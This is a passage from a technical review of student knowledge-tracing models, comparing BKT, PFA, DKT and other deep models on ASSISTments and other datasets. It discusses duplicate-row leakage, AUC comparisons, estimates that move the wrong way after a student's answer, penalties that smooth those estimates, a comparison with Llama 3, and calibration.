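The duplicates came from questions that involve more than one skill. Suppose a question needs both area and multiplication, and a student gets it wrong. The uncorrected ASSISTments file for 2009–10 stores this one answer as two rows, "area, wrong" and "multiplication, wrong". When software sorts the file into a history for each student, the two rows end up next to each other. DKT then receives "area, wrong" as the student's latest answer and has to predict the result for multiplication, which is the same because both rows record one answer. After enough of these pairs, the network learns to copy the previous result.

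A working tutor has to make its prediction before the student answers, so it can't use another row for the same answer. Using these rows also makes the comparison unfair, because basic BKT and PFA keep a separate record for each skill and can't use the row for area to predict the row for multiplication.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* found that 176,103 (38%) of the 459,208 rows with a skill label were repeat copies. The paper also tested how well a single quantity, the share of correct answers among a student's last ten, ranked the responses. Its AUC was 0.674 on the first copy of each answer but 0.965 on the repeat copies, which is far too high for such a crude summary of past work. According to the same paper, Xiong and colleagues had found that removing the duplicates cut DKT's AUC from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.75.

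Khajah and colleagues used the same data as Piech and colleagues, so their ASSISTments scores are doubtful too. One version of their extended BKT reached 0.90 by grouping individual exercises into skills. This would put both rows for an exercise into the same skill, which probably reintroduced the leak. Their results on the engineering and Spanish data are better evidence.

There are several ways to repair the file. *Stable and Faithful Explanations* kept one row per answer, labeled with whichever of the answer's skills was most common in the data. Gervet and colleagues turned each combination of skills into a new skill. Badran and Preisach (2026), cited in Saputra's *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (2026), studied ways of representing the sequence that avoid leakage.

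Leaks can also enter through quantities that researchers calculate. A natural measure of a question's difficulty is the share of students who got it right, but this share includes the answer that the model is supposed to predict. *Stable and Faithful Explanations* first tried leaving that answer out, which made things worse. If six of ten students get a question right, the score becomes five of nine, or 0.56, for a student who got it right and six of nine, or 0.67, for one who got it wrong. Within each question the lower score always means a correct answer, so the model learned to infer the answer from the score. New students' scores don't carry this signal, and AUC on the test data fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The researchers fixed this by calculating each difficulty score from separate groups of responses.

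Datasets with the same name can differ, even after a correction. Saputra compared a copy of the 2009 data from a public repository with the official corrected release. The two had 4,148 students in common, and for 817 of them, about one in five, the sequence of skills and answers differed. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Logistic regression against DKT on nine datasets

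Gervet and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons in 2020. They divided the students in each of nine datasets into five groups and tested the models on each group in turn. Their strongest alternative to DKT was a logistic regression that extends PFA. It predicts from the student's ability, the question's difficulty, and counts of past successes and failures, both on the skill and across all skills. The table shows its AUC beside that of DKT's best configuration.

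| Dataset | Logistic regression | DKT | DKT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish exercises | 0.863 | 0.832 | −0.031 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.772 | 0.757 | −0.015 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006 | 0.803 | 0.790 | −0.013 |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.831 | 0.821 | −0.010 |
| Squirrel AI | 0.765 | 0.772 | +0.007 |
| Engineering statics | 0.819 | 0.829 | +0.010 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.751 | 0.771 | +0.020 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.702 | 0.731 | +0.029 |
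| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.714 | 0.770 | +0.056 |

Logistic regression led on four datasets and DKT on five, and the median lead for DKT was 0.007. The largest lead, 0.056 on the 2017 dataset, was partly due to repeated attempts at the same question. When Gervet and colleagues kept only first attempts, it fell to 0.016.

DKT did well when many students had answered each question. The Bridge to Algebra data contain 1.8 million answers, but only four students answered the typical question, and DKT overfitted. The statics data have about a tenth as many answers, but 136 students answered the typical question, and DKT led. When Gervet and colleagues trained DKT and logistic regression on growing portions of the data from Squirrel AI, a tutoring platform for middle-school mathematics, logistic regression stayed ahead until there were about a million answers.

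DKT also gained from the order of answers. In the statics and 2017 data, students mostly work through the material in a fixed sequence. Gervet and colleagues trained a separate DKT model for each skill, with no information about other skills, and these models still beat logistic regression on both datasets. On the ASSISTments 2012 and Squirrel AI data, the separate models did worse than logistic regression, so DKT's lead there must depend on what students did on other skills.

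The length of a student's record also mattered. In the Spanish data, which had thousands of answers per student, DKT stopped improving after about 1,000, while logistic regression's running counts kept getting more informative. On the Squirrel AI data, however, DKT came close to its best accuracy after 10 answers from a new student, while logistic regression needed 60.

DKT may score lower than the table shows in a tutor that tracks skills. Gervet and colleagues usually got their best results from a version that makes one prediction per question instead of one per skill. With one prediction per skill, AUC fell from 0.772 to 0.704 on the Squirrel AI data and from 0.829 to 0.774 on statics, well below logistic regression on both. On ASSISTments 2012, AUC fell to 0.752, level with logistic regression. The skill-level version kept a clear lead only on ASSISTments 2015 and 2017. On the other datasets,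 DKT has to distinguish hard questions from easy ones to compete.

The attention model SAKT scored below DKT on every dataset. Pandey and Karypis had reported an AUC of 0.85 for it on ASSISTments 2015, but Gervet and colleagues got 0.73. They doubt the original figure because the same paper reported 0.82 for a simple network that used only the student's previous answer.

### Giving each model the same history

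Comparisons like these change both the type of model and the information it receives. When DKT beats PFA, for example, the reason could be the neural network or the extra information about the order of a student's answers and their performance on other skills.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations* separated the effect of the model from the effect of its inputs. Its main model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. The researchers first restricted XGBoost to quantities calculated from DKT's own input, such as the student's success rate on the skill and over the last ten answers. Its AUC was 0.717 on the repaired 2009 data and 0.697 on the 2012 data, close to DKT's 0.720 and 0.700. When they added question difficulty, earlier response times and the gaps between answers, XGBoost's AUC rose to 0.775 and 0.771. DKT gained little from extra inputs of this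 kind, reaching 0.723 and 0.708, although the researchers didn't tune it and a better design might use them well. On this evidence, a developer who wants better predictions might gain more from recording response times and question difficulty than from switching to a neural network.

Saputra's study examined the role of the length and order of a student's history in prediction. Its neural model was a GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM in DKT but with fewer gates. On the repository copy of the 2009 data, the GRU had an AUC of 0.747 and a Brier score of 0.180, compared with 0.698 and 0.198 for PFA. Adding counts of successes and failures on other skills to PFA, and training the GRU for longer, reduced the gap to about three-quarters of its original size. The GRU also did better on the corrected official data, with a Brier score of 0.185 against 0.197 for the extended PFA.

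On the 2015 data, the regression failed to converge on the first sample of 5,000 students, so Saputra set that result aside and drew 5,000 others. The GRU again did better, scoring 0.182 against the regression's 0.187 (lower is better).

In the earlier experiments, the GRU received the full sequence of answers and the regression received only counts. For the last experiment, Saputra drew 4,000 more students from the 2015 data and gave every model the same window, either the student's last answer or the last 20. One logistic regression used counts from the window. Another used the same counts plus three facts about order: whether the latest answer was correct, whether the latest answer on the current skill was correct, and how many questions ago the student gave that answer on the current skill. The table gives Brier scores on 20,592 responses from 582 test students, where lower is better.

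| History available | Logistic regression, counts only | Logistic regression, counts and order | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer | 0.17788 | 0.17788 | 0.18000 |
| Last 20 answers | 0.17667 | 0.17389 | 0.17514 |

With 20 answers, the GRU beat the regression that used only counts but lost by a tiny margin to the one that also used three simple facts about order. Resampling the test students gave a 95% interval of 0.00008 to 0.00243 for that margin, which only just excludes zero.

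Saputra ran this experiment alone, on data more than ten years old. Saputra trained the GRU from a single random starting point, split the students once and tested no attention models. The students averaged about 35 answers each, so the 20-answer window left out part of the record for many predictions. The experiment shows that beating PFA is weak evidence for a neural network, because PFA ignores the order of answers, but it doesn't show that logistic regression is generally better.

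### How much of the error a better model could remove

All of these models leave most of the error in place. On Saputra's 2009 test data, predicting the overall success rate for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.220, and the GRU lowers it only to 0.180. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, explain why some of the remainder will never go away. If the true chance of a correct answer, given the student's history and the question, is p and the model predicts q, then

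expected log-loss = [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first bracket is the uncertainty in the answer, which no model can reduce because it doesn't contain q. The second is the model's error, which is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.7, a perfect model still has an expected loss of 0.61. A model that predicts 0.6 has a loss of 0.63, with an error of 0.02, and one that predicts 0.9 has a loss of 0.76, with an error of 0.15. A low benchmark score can therefore result from a poor model or from unpredictable answers. More information, such as response times, can lower the first bracket because it changes p.

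Nobody knows the true probability p that a real student will answer correctly, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it with context tree weighting, a method from data compression. Their version predicts each answer from the question and up to five earlier answers. They converted each prediction into an uncertainty between 0 and 1 bit, where a 50% chance is 1 bit and a 90% chance is 0.47. Then they sorted the responses into five bands by uncertainty and checked where a neural network predicted better than context tree weighting.

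Accuracy, the share of answers predicted correctly, improved mostly in the most uncertain band, where the simple method gives a chance of success between about 24% and 76%. On data from a 2020 education challenge at the NeurIPS conference, it rose by 8.9 percentage points in that band and by 0.3 points in the least uncertain one. On Algebra 2005, it rose by 2.8 points in the most uncertain band and hardly changed in the others. The main deep models followed the same broad pattern on the NeurIPS data. This means the uncertain cases contain some predictable patterns that neural networks detect and the simple method misses.

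Decisions about mastery mostly involve easier predictions. The usual mastery threshold, equivalent to a 0.865 chance of a correct answer in the earlier BKT example, corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.57 bits. That falls in the middle band, where the neural network improved the Brier score by 0.016 on the NeurIPS data and 0.004 on Algebra 2005, compared with 0.038 and 0.068 in the top band. This suggests that the networks help least with students who are close to moving on, though the comparison is rough because the bands are based on the simple method's predictions, not a tutor's.

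Jiang and colleagues also ran fifteen deep models on three datasets. On the NeurIPS data, AUC ranged from 0.748 for SAKT to 0.801 for simpleKT, a recent attention model. DKT scored 0.766, so newer designs have made real progress on this dataset. They have made almost no progress on ASSISTments 2015, where fourteen of the fifteen models scored between 0.701 and 0.728. DKT scored 0.727, the second highest of those fourteen.

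ATKT, a network with adversarial training, was the exception on ASSISTments 2015, scoring 0.807. A variant called ATKTFix scored 0.721. Because ATKT was 0.08 ahead of all its rivals and the "fixed" version scored in the same range as they did, researchers should check for leaked answers before crediting ATKT's design.

### Where the lead appears during practice

In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) trained BKT, PFA, DKT and DKVMN (the memory model) and calculated AUC separately for students' first attempt at a skill, second attempt, and so on. They used ASSISTments data from 2019 to 2024, covering the four most practised skills and 4,743 students with at least eight attempts at a skill.

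| Attempt at the skill | BKT | PFA | DKT | DKVMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.635 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.659 | 0.657 | 0.698 | 0.702 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.737 |
| 8 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.759 |

At the first attempt at a skill, BKT and PFA have no information about the student and predict no better than chance. DKT and DKVMN can use answers on other skills, which gives them a lead of about 0.14 or 0.15. The lead shrinks to about 0.03 by the third attempt and about 0.02 by the eighth. This repeated a 2021 finding on the older 2009 data. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a logistic regression with counts across all skills, which could also have used those earlier answers at the first attempt, so the early lead may come more from the extra information than from the networks.

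This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that more than 93% of the most uncertain predictions came after a student's first 20 answers. A student who has answered 200 questions in a course can still encounter a new skill.

The type of question affected AUC more than the choice of model did. DKT's AUC was 0.808 on fill-in-the-blank questions, 0.695 on multiple-choice questions with one right answer and 0.593 on questions that asked students to put items in order. BKT's scores were 0.768, 0.654 and 0.568. The ordering result comes from only four questions, but the drop for multiple choice is based on more than 70,000 responses. Zhang and colleagues suggest guessing as one possible reason. Adding multiple-choice questions to a platform could therefore lower its model's AUC even if the model is as good as before.

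Results from a large commercial tutor vary even more. In *Targeting Design-Loop Adaptivity*, Fancsali, Li and colleagues compared DKT with basic BKT using 2018–19 school-year records of 252,036 students from MATHia, Carnegie Learning's mathematics tutor. They trained both models separately on each of 308 lessons. DKT's median lead was 0.068, but the gaps ranged from 0.080 in BKT's favour to 0.307 in DKT's.

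Some of the largest gaps between DKT and BKT may reflect the design of the lesson more than what students know. In one lesson, where students check whether a proposed solution to an equation is right, DKT's AUC was 0.968 and BKT's was 0.684. Fancsali and colleagues found that the lesson's skill labels did not distinguish correct proposed solutions from incorrect ones, and that students could sometimes complete a step by typing whatever number made the two sides match. DKT may have learned these patterns. Only 0.2% of students failed to master the lesson, so the tutor's own figures had shown no sign of a problem. Fourteen of the twenty lessons with the biggest gaps involved solving equations with the tutor's menus. Fancsali and colleagues propose using large gaps to find lessons that need redesigning, which is a good use for DKT even in a tutor that still makes its decisions with BKT.

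### What a gap of 0.01 or 0.05 in AUC means

AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect response, that a model ranks in the right order. A model whose AUC is 0.01 higher than another's ranks one more pair correctly out of every hundred, and a model whose AUC is 0.05 higher ranks five more. A researcher can't work out from AUC what share of students a tutor would treat differently under the two models.

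Whether a gap of 0.01 in AUC is real depends on the number of students and on how the researcher compares the models. When *Stable and Faithful Explanations* resampled the students in its 2009 data, the 95% interval for DKT's AUC ran from 0.712 to 0.728. A gap of 0.01 between two papers that tested different students from a dataset of that size could easily be due to chance. The 2012 data had nine times as many students, and the interval narrowed to 0.697 to 0.703. Testing both models on the same responses can detect even smaller gaps.

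Even an AUC gap of 0.05 means little if the scores come from different papers, because differences in data, setup and scoring can affect AUC more than the choice between two good models. Averaging AUC across skills instead of pooling the responses may have lowered BKT's score by 0.06 in the 2015 comparison, and duplicate rows raised DKT's score by more than 0.10. On the Squirrel AI data, having DKT make one prediction per skill instead of one per question lowered its score by nearly 0.07.

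In a fair test on the same responses, an AUC gain of 0.05 is a large improvement in prediction, and its value to a tutor depends on where it comes from. A gain on first attempts could help the tutor decide which skills a new student can skip, but it won't help much in deciding when to stop practice several answers later. A gain from better judging which questions are hard will help the tutor choose the next question. A gain from habits that a particular menu encourages may vanish when someone redesigns the menu. A developer can find the source of the gain by calculating AUC separately for each skill, attempt number and question type, which requires no new data.

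## How deep models' estimates move as a student works

Even when broken down by skill and attempt, AUC measures only how well a model ranks answers. A tutor follows one student and acts on estimates that change after every answer, so the direction and size of those changes matter too. If a student gets a decimals question wrong and the estimate for decimals rises above the mastery threshold, the tutor will stop the practice too early, even if the model's AUC is high.

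Few studies measure how deep models' estimates change as a student works. *A Systematic Review of Deep Knowledge Tracing (2015-2025)* (Krivich, Hooshyar and colleagues, 2025) covers 84 studies. Of these, 76 reported AUC, but only three (3.6%) calculated how stable the estimates were over time. Another 62 showed example plots, usually for a few students. Such plots can show that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs.

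### Wrong-way moves and sudden jumps

Yeung and Yeung noticed two faults when they plotted DKT's estimates for one ASSISTments student. One was that the estimate for a skill sometimes rose after the student got a question on that skill wrong, or fell after a correct answer. For example, the student's sixth answer was a mistake in subtracting whole numbers, and the estimate for that skill went up. Yeung and Yeung call this the reconstruction problem, because the output fails to reproduce the answer the network has just received.

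The other fault, which they call waviness, is that estimates swing between high and low. While the student worked on ordering decimals and fractions, the estimates for subtraction and absolute value, which the student wasn't practising, also rose and fell sharply.

Yeung and Yeung trace the reconstruction problem to the unscored predictions described earlier, using the example of ordering decimals and fractions. Students got 82% of fractions questions wrong right after a mistake on decimals, but only 9% (159 of 1,702) after a correct decimals answer. The latest decimals answer therefore strongly predicts the next fractions answer, however the network's decimals estimate changes.

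Yeung and Yeung suggest that waviness comes from the hidden state, which all the skills share. In the student's plot, most estimates fell together after a wrong answer and rose together after a correct one. They consider this unreasonable, because a mistake on one skill doesn't mean the student has lost the others.

But it may be right as a prediction of the next answer. If the student's attention has drifted, which is how Khajah and colleagues explain why recent answers matter, one mistake can be a sign of worse results on every skill for the next few questions.

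### Penalties for both faults

Yeung and Yeung's remedy adds three penalties to the training loss. The reconstruction penalty applies DKT's usual loss to the answer just given:

r = average of −[a × ln(p) + (1 − a) × ln(1 − p)]

Here a is 1 or 0, as before, and p is the new estimate for the skill that the student has just practised. The waviness penalties measure how far the estimates move from one step to the next, averaged over all steps and all skills:

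w₁ = average of |yₜ₊₁ − yₜ|

w₂² = average of (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)²

If one estimate moves from 0.80 to 0.50, it adds 0.30 to the sum behind w₁ and 0.09 to the sum behind w₂². Squaring makes a single large jump cost more than several small ones of the same total size. The new loss is

new loss = loss + λᵣ × r + λ₁ × w₁ + λ₂ × w₂²

where the three λ values set the strength of each penalty. For the ASSISTments 2009 data, Yeung and Yeung chose 0.1, 0.003 and 3.

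The table shows their results without and with the penalties, as the share of moves in the wrong direction. They reported the share in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, and the conversion assumes that every estimate moved at least slightly.

| Dataset | Moves in the wrong direction | Average change per estimate (w₁) | AUC for the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 35% → 28% | 0.083 → 0.023 | 0.821 → 0.823 |
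| ASSISTments 2015 | 19% → 9% | 0.028 → 0.012 | 0.737 → 0.737 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 44% → 35% | 0.069 → 0.015 | 0.734 → 0.729 |
| Engineering statics | 63% → 26% | 0.136 → 0.007 | 0.816 → 0.835 |
| Simulated students | 58% → 5% | 0.043 → 0.020 | 0.826 → 0.826 |

Without the penalties, DKT's estimates moved in the wrong direction between a fifth and nearly two-thirds of the time. AUC did not reflect this. On the statics data, most moves were in the wrong direction, but DKT's AUC was about as high as on ASSISTments 2009.

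The statics figure also reflects Yeung and Yeung's decision to give the model one output for each of 1,223 exercises instead of one per skill. If students seldom repeat an exercise immediately, training almost never checks the model's estimate for an exercise right after a student has answered it. The simulated students are an extreme case, since they all answered the same 50 exercises in the same order. An estimate that moves the wrong way does less harm for an exercise that never comes back than for a skill the tutor is about to stop teaching.

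### Correct answers that lower the estimate

Similar faults appear in DKVMN, the model with separate memory tables. In *Deep Trustworthy Knowledge Tracing*, Ha, Hwang and colleagues (2018) looked for questions where a correct answer lowered the estimate for that same question. On ASSISTments 2009, 7% of questions had such drops. The average drop was 0.16, and the largest took the estimate from 0.90 to 0.34. On the statics data, 29% of questions had drops, but these averaged less than 0.01. Drops as large as those on ASSISTments could easily lead a tutoring system to send a student back to practise a skill, while the statics drops would hardly affect its decisions.

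Ha and colleagues added a penalty that applies only after correct answers:

penalty = sum of (old estimate − new estimate)², over all questions whose estimate fell

The penalty is a monotonicity constraint, which pushes estimates in one direction only. When the penalty was suitably weighted, the drops disappeared on ASSISTments 2009 and on simulated data, and affected only 0.4% of questions on statics. AUC changed by less than 0.005.

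The penalty covers every question, not just the one the student answered. Ha and colleagues wanted it to prevent what they call catastrophic forgetting, in which training on common questions overwrites what the network had learned about rare ones. On ASSISTments 2009, AUC without the penalty was 0.797 for the ten most common questions and 0.765 for the ten rarest. With the penalty, it was 0.798 for the common questions and 0.808 for the rare ones.

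This is weak evidence that the penalty fixed forgetting. The ten rarest questions make up only 0.18% of the data, or fewer than 600 answers, so the improvement could be due to chance. Rare questions may also have lower scores simply because the network has few examples to learn from. The statics data show a larger gap, 0.769 against 0.637, but the rarest questions in that dataset are even rarer.

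In another test, Ha and colleagues switched off the step in which DKVMN erases part of its memory, then simulated a student who answered every question correctly, in order from hardest to easiest. The average estimate fell with these correct answers, so the part of the model that is supposed to represent learning was lowering the estimates.

With the penalty, the average rose to 1. The penalty rewards this rise, so the rise doesn't show that the new estimates were accurate. A student who spends three weeks answering geometry questions correctly may forget some algebra, but the penalty discourages the model from lowering the algebra estimate during that time. Ha and colleagues argue that their model still captures natural forgetting because its AUC didn't fall. But failing to capture forgetting would barely lower AUC if few students in the data returned to a skill after a long break.

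They deliberately left wrong answers out of the penalty. A wrong answer can be a near miss, and they cite research in which unsuccessful attempts improved later learning, so a rule that every mistake must lower the estimate would be harder to justify than one about correct answers.

In 2021, Pan and Tezuka trained DKT on artificial answer sequences before real ones, to give it some prior information about how students acquire skills.

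### Problems with several steps

Waviness follows a regular pattern when each problem has a fixed series of steps. In *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems* (2022), Qiao Zhang, Zeyu Chen and two co-authors studied data from a fractions tutor with 14 skills. Adding fractions with different denominators took eight steps, each with its own skill. One student kept getting three of these steps right, but DKT's estimates for them still cycled between high and low.

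The training loss explains why. If the steps always come in the same order, training scores the estimate for the final step only once per problem, just before the student reaches that step. At the other seven steps, the estimate can take almost any value without raising the loss. A tutor choosing the next problem needs all the estimates at once, most of which training hasn't scored.

Zhang and colleagues changed the loss so that it scores the model's estimate for every skill at every step, using the student's next answer on that skill as the target. If a student's next question on common denominators comes 12 steps later and the student gets it right, the estimate for that skill should be high at each step until then. The loss doesn't score estimates for a skill after the student's last question on it.

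This loss has an advantage over penalising movement because its target is something the student did. The estimate becomes a forecast of the next attempt at the skill, whenever that comes. But the same answer counts once for every step in the gap, so rarely practised skills can weigh heavily in the loss. The student may also have learned the skill during the gap, so the loss can reward a high estimate from before the learning happened. Yeung and Yeung had proposed a related loss that scores each estimate against all later answers and gives less weight to distant ones.

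With the new loss, the cycling largely disappeared from one student's estimates, which were shown as a coloured grid. Zhang and colleagues didn't report accuracy or stability for the other students. The student in the grid began with ten problems on adding fractions with the same denominator, and both versions of DKT raised their estimates for multiplication and for adding fractions with different denominators before the student had tried either. That could be a sensible inference from related skills or a mistake, and we can't tell which from the grid.

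### Telling errors from reasonable moves

An estimate that moves against the student's latest answer can be right, since the question may have been unusually hard, the student may have been away for a week, or answers on related skills may point the other way, but these explanations mostly don't apply to plain DKT. When its input is only the skill and the result, it has no direct information about the question's difficulty or the time since the last answer. Earlier answers on related skills add no new evidence in Yeung and Yeung's comparison of the estimates just before and just after a single answer, because the network had already received all of those earlier answers.

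Yeung (2019), in *Deep-IRT*, built a model that makes it possible to rule out difficulty directly. Deep-IRT adds two small networks to DKVMN, one that estimates the student's ability on a skill and one that estimates the skill's difficulty. It then calculates

P(correct) = σ(3 × ability − difficulty)

A skill's difficulty stays fixed once training ends, so the prediction for that skill changes only when the student's estimated ability changes. Yeung picked a student at random and plotted the estimates over the first 50 answers. They changed smoothly, but the student's estimated ability on equations with more than two steps went up after a wrong answer on them. Correct answers on simpler equations also lowered the estimate for the longer ones, and labelling the number "ability" made these errors easier to see but did not fix them.

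An estimate might rise after a mistake for better reasons, such as the student learning from the worked solution. PFA and BKT both allow for this. In the earlier PFA example, another wrong answer raises the predicted chance of success from 0.71 to 0.73.

The tutor's choice of questions can have the same effect. If the tutor follows each mistake with an easier question, the student's chance of getting the next question right may go up. DKT's prediction should then rise too, but the rise wouldn't mean that the student had moved closer to mastery.

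Changing a student's last answer is a fairer test of a model than comparing its estimates before and after that answer. A developer can run the model twice on the same history, once with the last answer marked correct and once with it marked wrong, so that the elapsed time, the question's difficulty and all the earlier answers stay the same. The estimate should normally be at least as high after a correct answer as after a wrong one. PFA passes in the example, with 0.77 after a correct answer and 0.73 after a wrong one, even though both are higher than the estimate before the answer. BKT passes whenever guess + slip is no more than 1. If a deep model fails, the most plausible remaining explanation that wouldn't count against the model is that the tutor sets harder questions after correct answers. The developer can check this by giving the model each question's difficulty.

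This test can show whether estimates move in the wrong direction, but not whether they move by the right amount. To check the amount, a developer needs students' next answers on the same skill. Suppose a model raised its estimate from 0.55 to 0.70 after each of 1,000 wrong answers, and the students then tried another question on that skill. The rise was justified as a prediction if about 700 of those next answers were right, but the estimate should have stayed at 0.55 if only about 550 were. If the logs contain no such follow-up questions, the developer would have to add some to the tutoring system.

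Simulated students offer another check, because researchers know their abilities. Those in Yeung and Yeung's data had a fixed ability on each of five concepts and didn't learn, forget or take breaks. A correct answer could only be evidence of higher ability, so the 58% of changes in the estimates that went the wrong way were all errors.

### Whether smoother estimates are truer

Yeung and Yeung trained the model with penalties for reconstruction error and waviness, used measures of both to choose the penalties' strength, and then reported those measures as results. Their before-and-after results therefore can't show that the penalties made the estimates more accurate.

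Results from simulated students suggest that the reconstruction penalty can go too far. Yeung and Yeung calculated a second AUC, which compares each new estimate with the answer the student has just given. The penalties raised it from 0.864 to 0.999. Because these students had at least a 25% chance of guessing any exercise correctly, and about 59% of their answers were correct, even their true chances of success could not score above 0.88.

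A good estimate could score somewhat higher than 0.88, because it takes the latest answer into account. But a score of 0.999 means nearly every correct answer led to a higher estimate than nearly every wrong one. A weak student's lucky guess on a hard exercise would rank above a strong student's slip on an easy one. The network was close to repeating the latest answer, which the tutor already has.

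Low waviness doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A model that always predicts 0.60 for every student has no waviness at all. In the BKT example at the start, one correct answer raised the predicted chance of success from 0.48 to 0.75, a large jump that is right if BKT's assumptions and parameters are correct. Yeung and Yeung found that stronger waviness penalties also reduced the average size of moves in the right direction, so smoothing can make a model slower to respond when a student learns something. They say they don't know how low waviness should be, because skills are more closely connected in some courses than in others.

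The best evidence for the penalties comes from the statics dataset, where AUC rose by 0.019. That dataset has only 333 students for 1,223 exercises, so the penalties may have stopped the network from fitting accidental patterns. On the other four datasets, AUC changed by 0.006 or less.

A more recent model predicted better than ordinary DKT, but its estimates moved more between attempts. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, added teaching rules to a version of DKT. Two correct answers in a row on a skill or exercise activate a "mastered" signal, three wrong answers activate a "not mastered" signal, and training sets how strongly each signal affects the prediction. They tested the model on Estonian sixth-graders' mathematics records. With full training data and the longest histories, its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for ordinary DKT. Its estimates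 moved in the wrong direction 36% of the time instead of 44%, but they changed more between attempts at the same skill, by an average of 0.17 instead of 0.13.

The test group had only 30 students, so these results are uncertain. The rules may also not fully explain them, because the new model included a running average of the student's past work on the same skill or exercise and relied mainly on that. The wrong-direction figures are hard to interpret too. The paper defines them by the answer that follows a change in the estimate, which tests prediction, but its example uses the answer that came before, which tests how the model responds to evidence. Even so, the model that predicted better had the less smooth estimates.

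### DKT compared with language models

Some developers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as tutors. Such a model could in principle also estimate what a student knows from the student's record, without a separate knowledge tracing model. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave the model the number, skill name and result of each question a student had already answered, and asked it for a 1 if the student's next answer would be correct and a 0 if not. They then calculated a probability from the model's scores for the two digits.

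They tested Llama as released and after fine-tuning (further training) on records from the ASSISTments dataset they used to train DKT. They used a different part of the 2009–10 data from the file with duplicate rows and kept only questions with a single skill, so the AUC scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

| Model | AUC | Moves in the wrong direction | Average change between attempts at a skill | Training time |
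|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.83 | 41% | 0.11 | 51 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 0.69 | 50% | 0.12 | none |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 45% | 0.29 | 198 hours |

DKT predicted best and needed by far the fewest resources to train. Llama as released is another model whose estimates were smooth but inaccurate. They moved about as little as DKT's, but their direction was no better than chance. Fine-tuning improved the direction slightly and made the changes much larger. In a plot of one student's 45 answers, Hooshyar and colleagues counted 19 estimates that moved the wrong way for the fine-tuned model and 9 for DKT.

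In Hooshyar and colleagues' study, 41% of DKT's updates went in the wrong direction, which doesn't support their description of the updates as stable and "directionally correct". Some of those updates may be reasonable, because the study compared consecutive attempts at the same skill, and a student may have answered many questions on other skills in between. The same is true for Llama, so comparing the two models is more informative than either rate alone.

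The experiment doesn't show what language models in general can do. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The prompts also left out the text of the questions, which is the information a language model is best equipped to use. Hooshyar and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which two larger models, GPT-4 and GLM-4, matched deep knowledge tracing models at predicting single answers when the prompts included detailed text.

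*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Abboud, 2026) compared several language models with specialised knowledge tracing models and found that the knowledge tracing models predicted students' answers more accurately. The language models were also orders of magnitude slower and more expensive to run. Accuracy, speed and cost don't show whether a language model's estimates change sensibly as a student works.

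The benchmark *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) comes closer to that question. Its prompts ask a language model whether a student has mastered a skill, whether the student will answer the next question correctly and what exact answer the student will give. The benchmark leaves the mastery predictions out of its evaluation, on the grounds that language models can handle correctness but not hidden mastery. Those predictions would also have been difficult to score, because the logs record answers and not mastery. Changing the last answer in a student's record, asking again and comparing the two predictions would avoid that difficulty, because it requires no record of what the student really knew.

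## Calibration, uncertainty and explanations

Changing a student's last answer tests which way a model's estimate moves. A tutor that acts on the estimate also needs its size to be accurate. When the model predicts 0.70, about seven in ten such answers should be right. Some systems also report the uncertainty of a prediction or explain it. The estimates, uncertainties and explanations can all be misleading even when the model ranks students well.

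### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Suppose 400 students each answer one question, and a model sorts them into four groups of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Share who answered correctly | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 too high |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.55 | none |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 too low |
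| Strongest | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 too low |

The model ranks the groups in the right order, so its AUC is 0.81, the same as if it had predicted each group's true success rate. Its average prediction of 0.625 also matches the overall success rate. But its prediction for the weakest students is nearly double their true success rate. A tutor that offered extra teaching to anyone with a predicted chance below 0.40 would offer it to nobody, although a quarter of the students get only 25% right.

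A model can also miss many wrong answers even when its probabilities are accurate. Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues, in *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms*, tested an LSTM and SAKT on a sixth-grade mathematics course, using data from more than 500,000 students. Both models had an AUC of 0.81. But when the researchers treated any probability above 0.5 as a prediction of a correct answer, the models identified only 48% to 49% of the wrong answers. They warn that a tutor relying on these predictions would miss many gaps in students' knowledge.

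A low detection rate doesn't show that a model's probabilities are wrong. In the invented example, even a perfectly calibrated model would detect only half of the wrong answers, about the same share as the real models did. It would predict each group's true share of correct answers, which is below 0.5 only for the weakest group, and that group gave 75 of the 150 wrong answers.

Yamkovenko and colleagues also found that isolated mistakes were harder to predict than mistakes in a streak. They suggest that many isolated mistakes are slips by capable students, which no model could predict. A tutor can catch more wrong answers by raising the cut-off, but it will also flag more students who would have answered correctly.

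### New students in a working mathematics system

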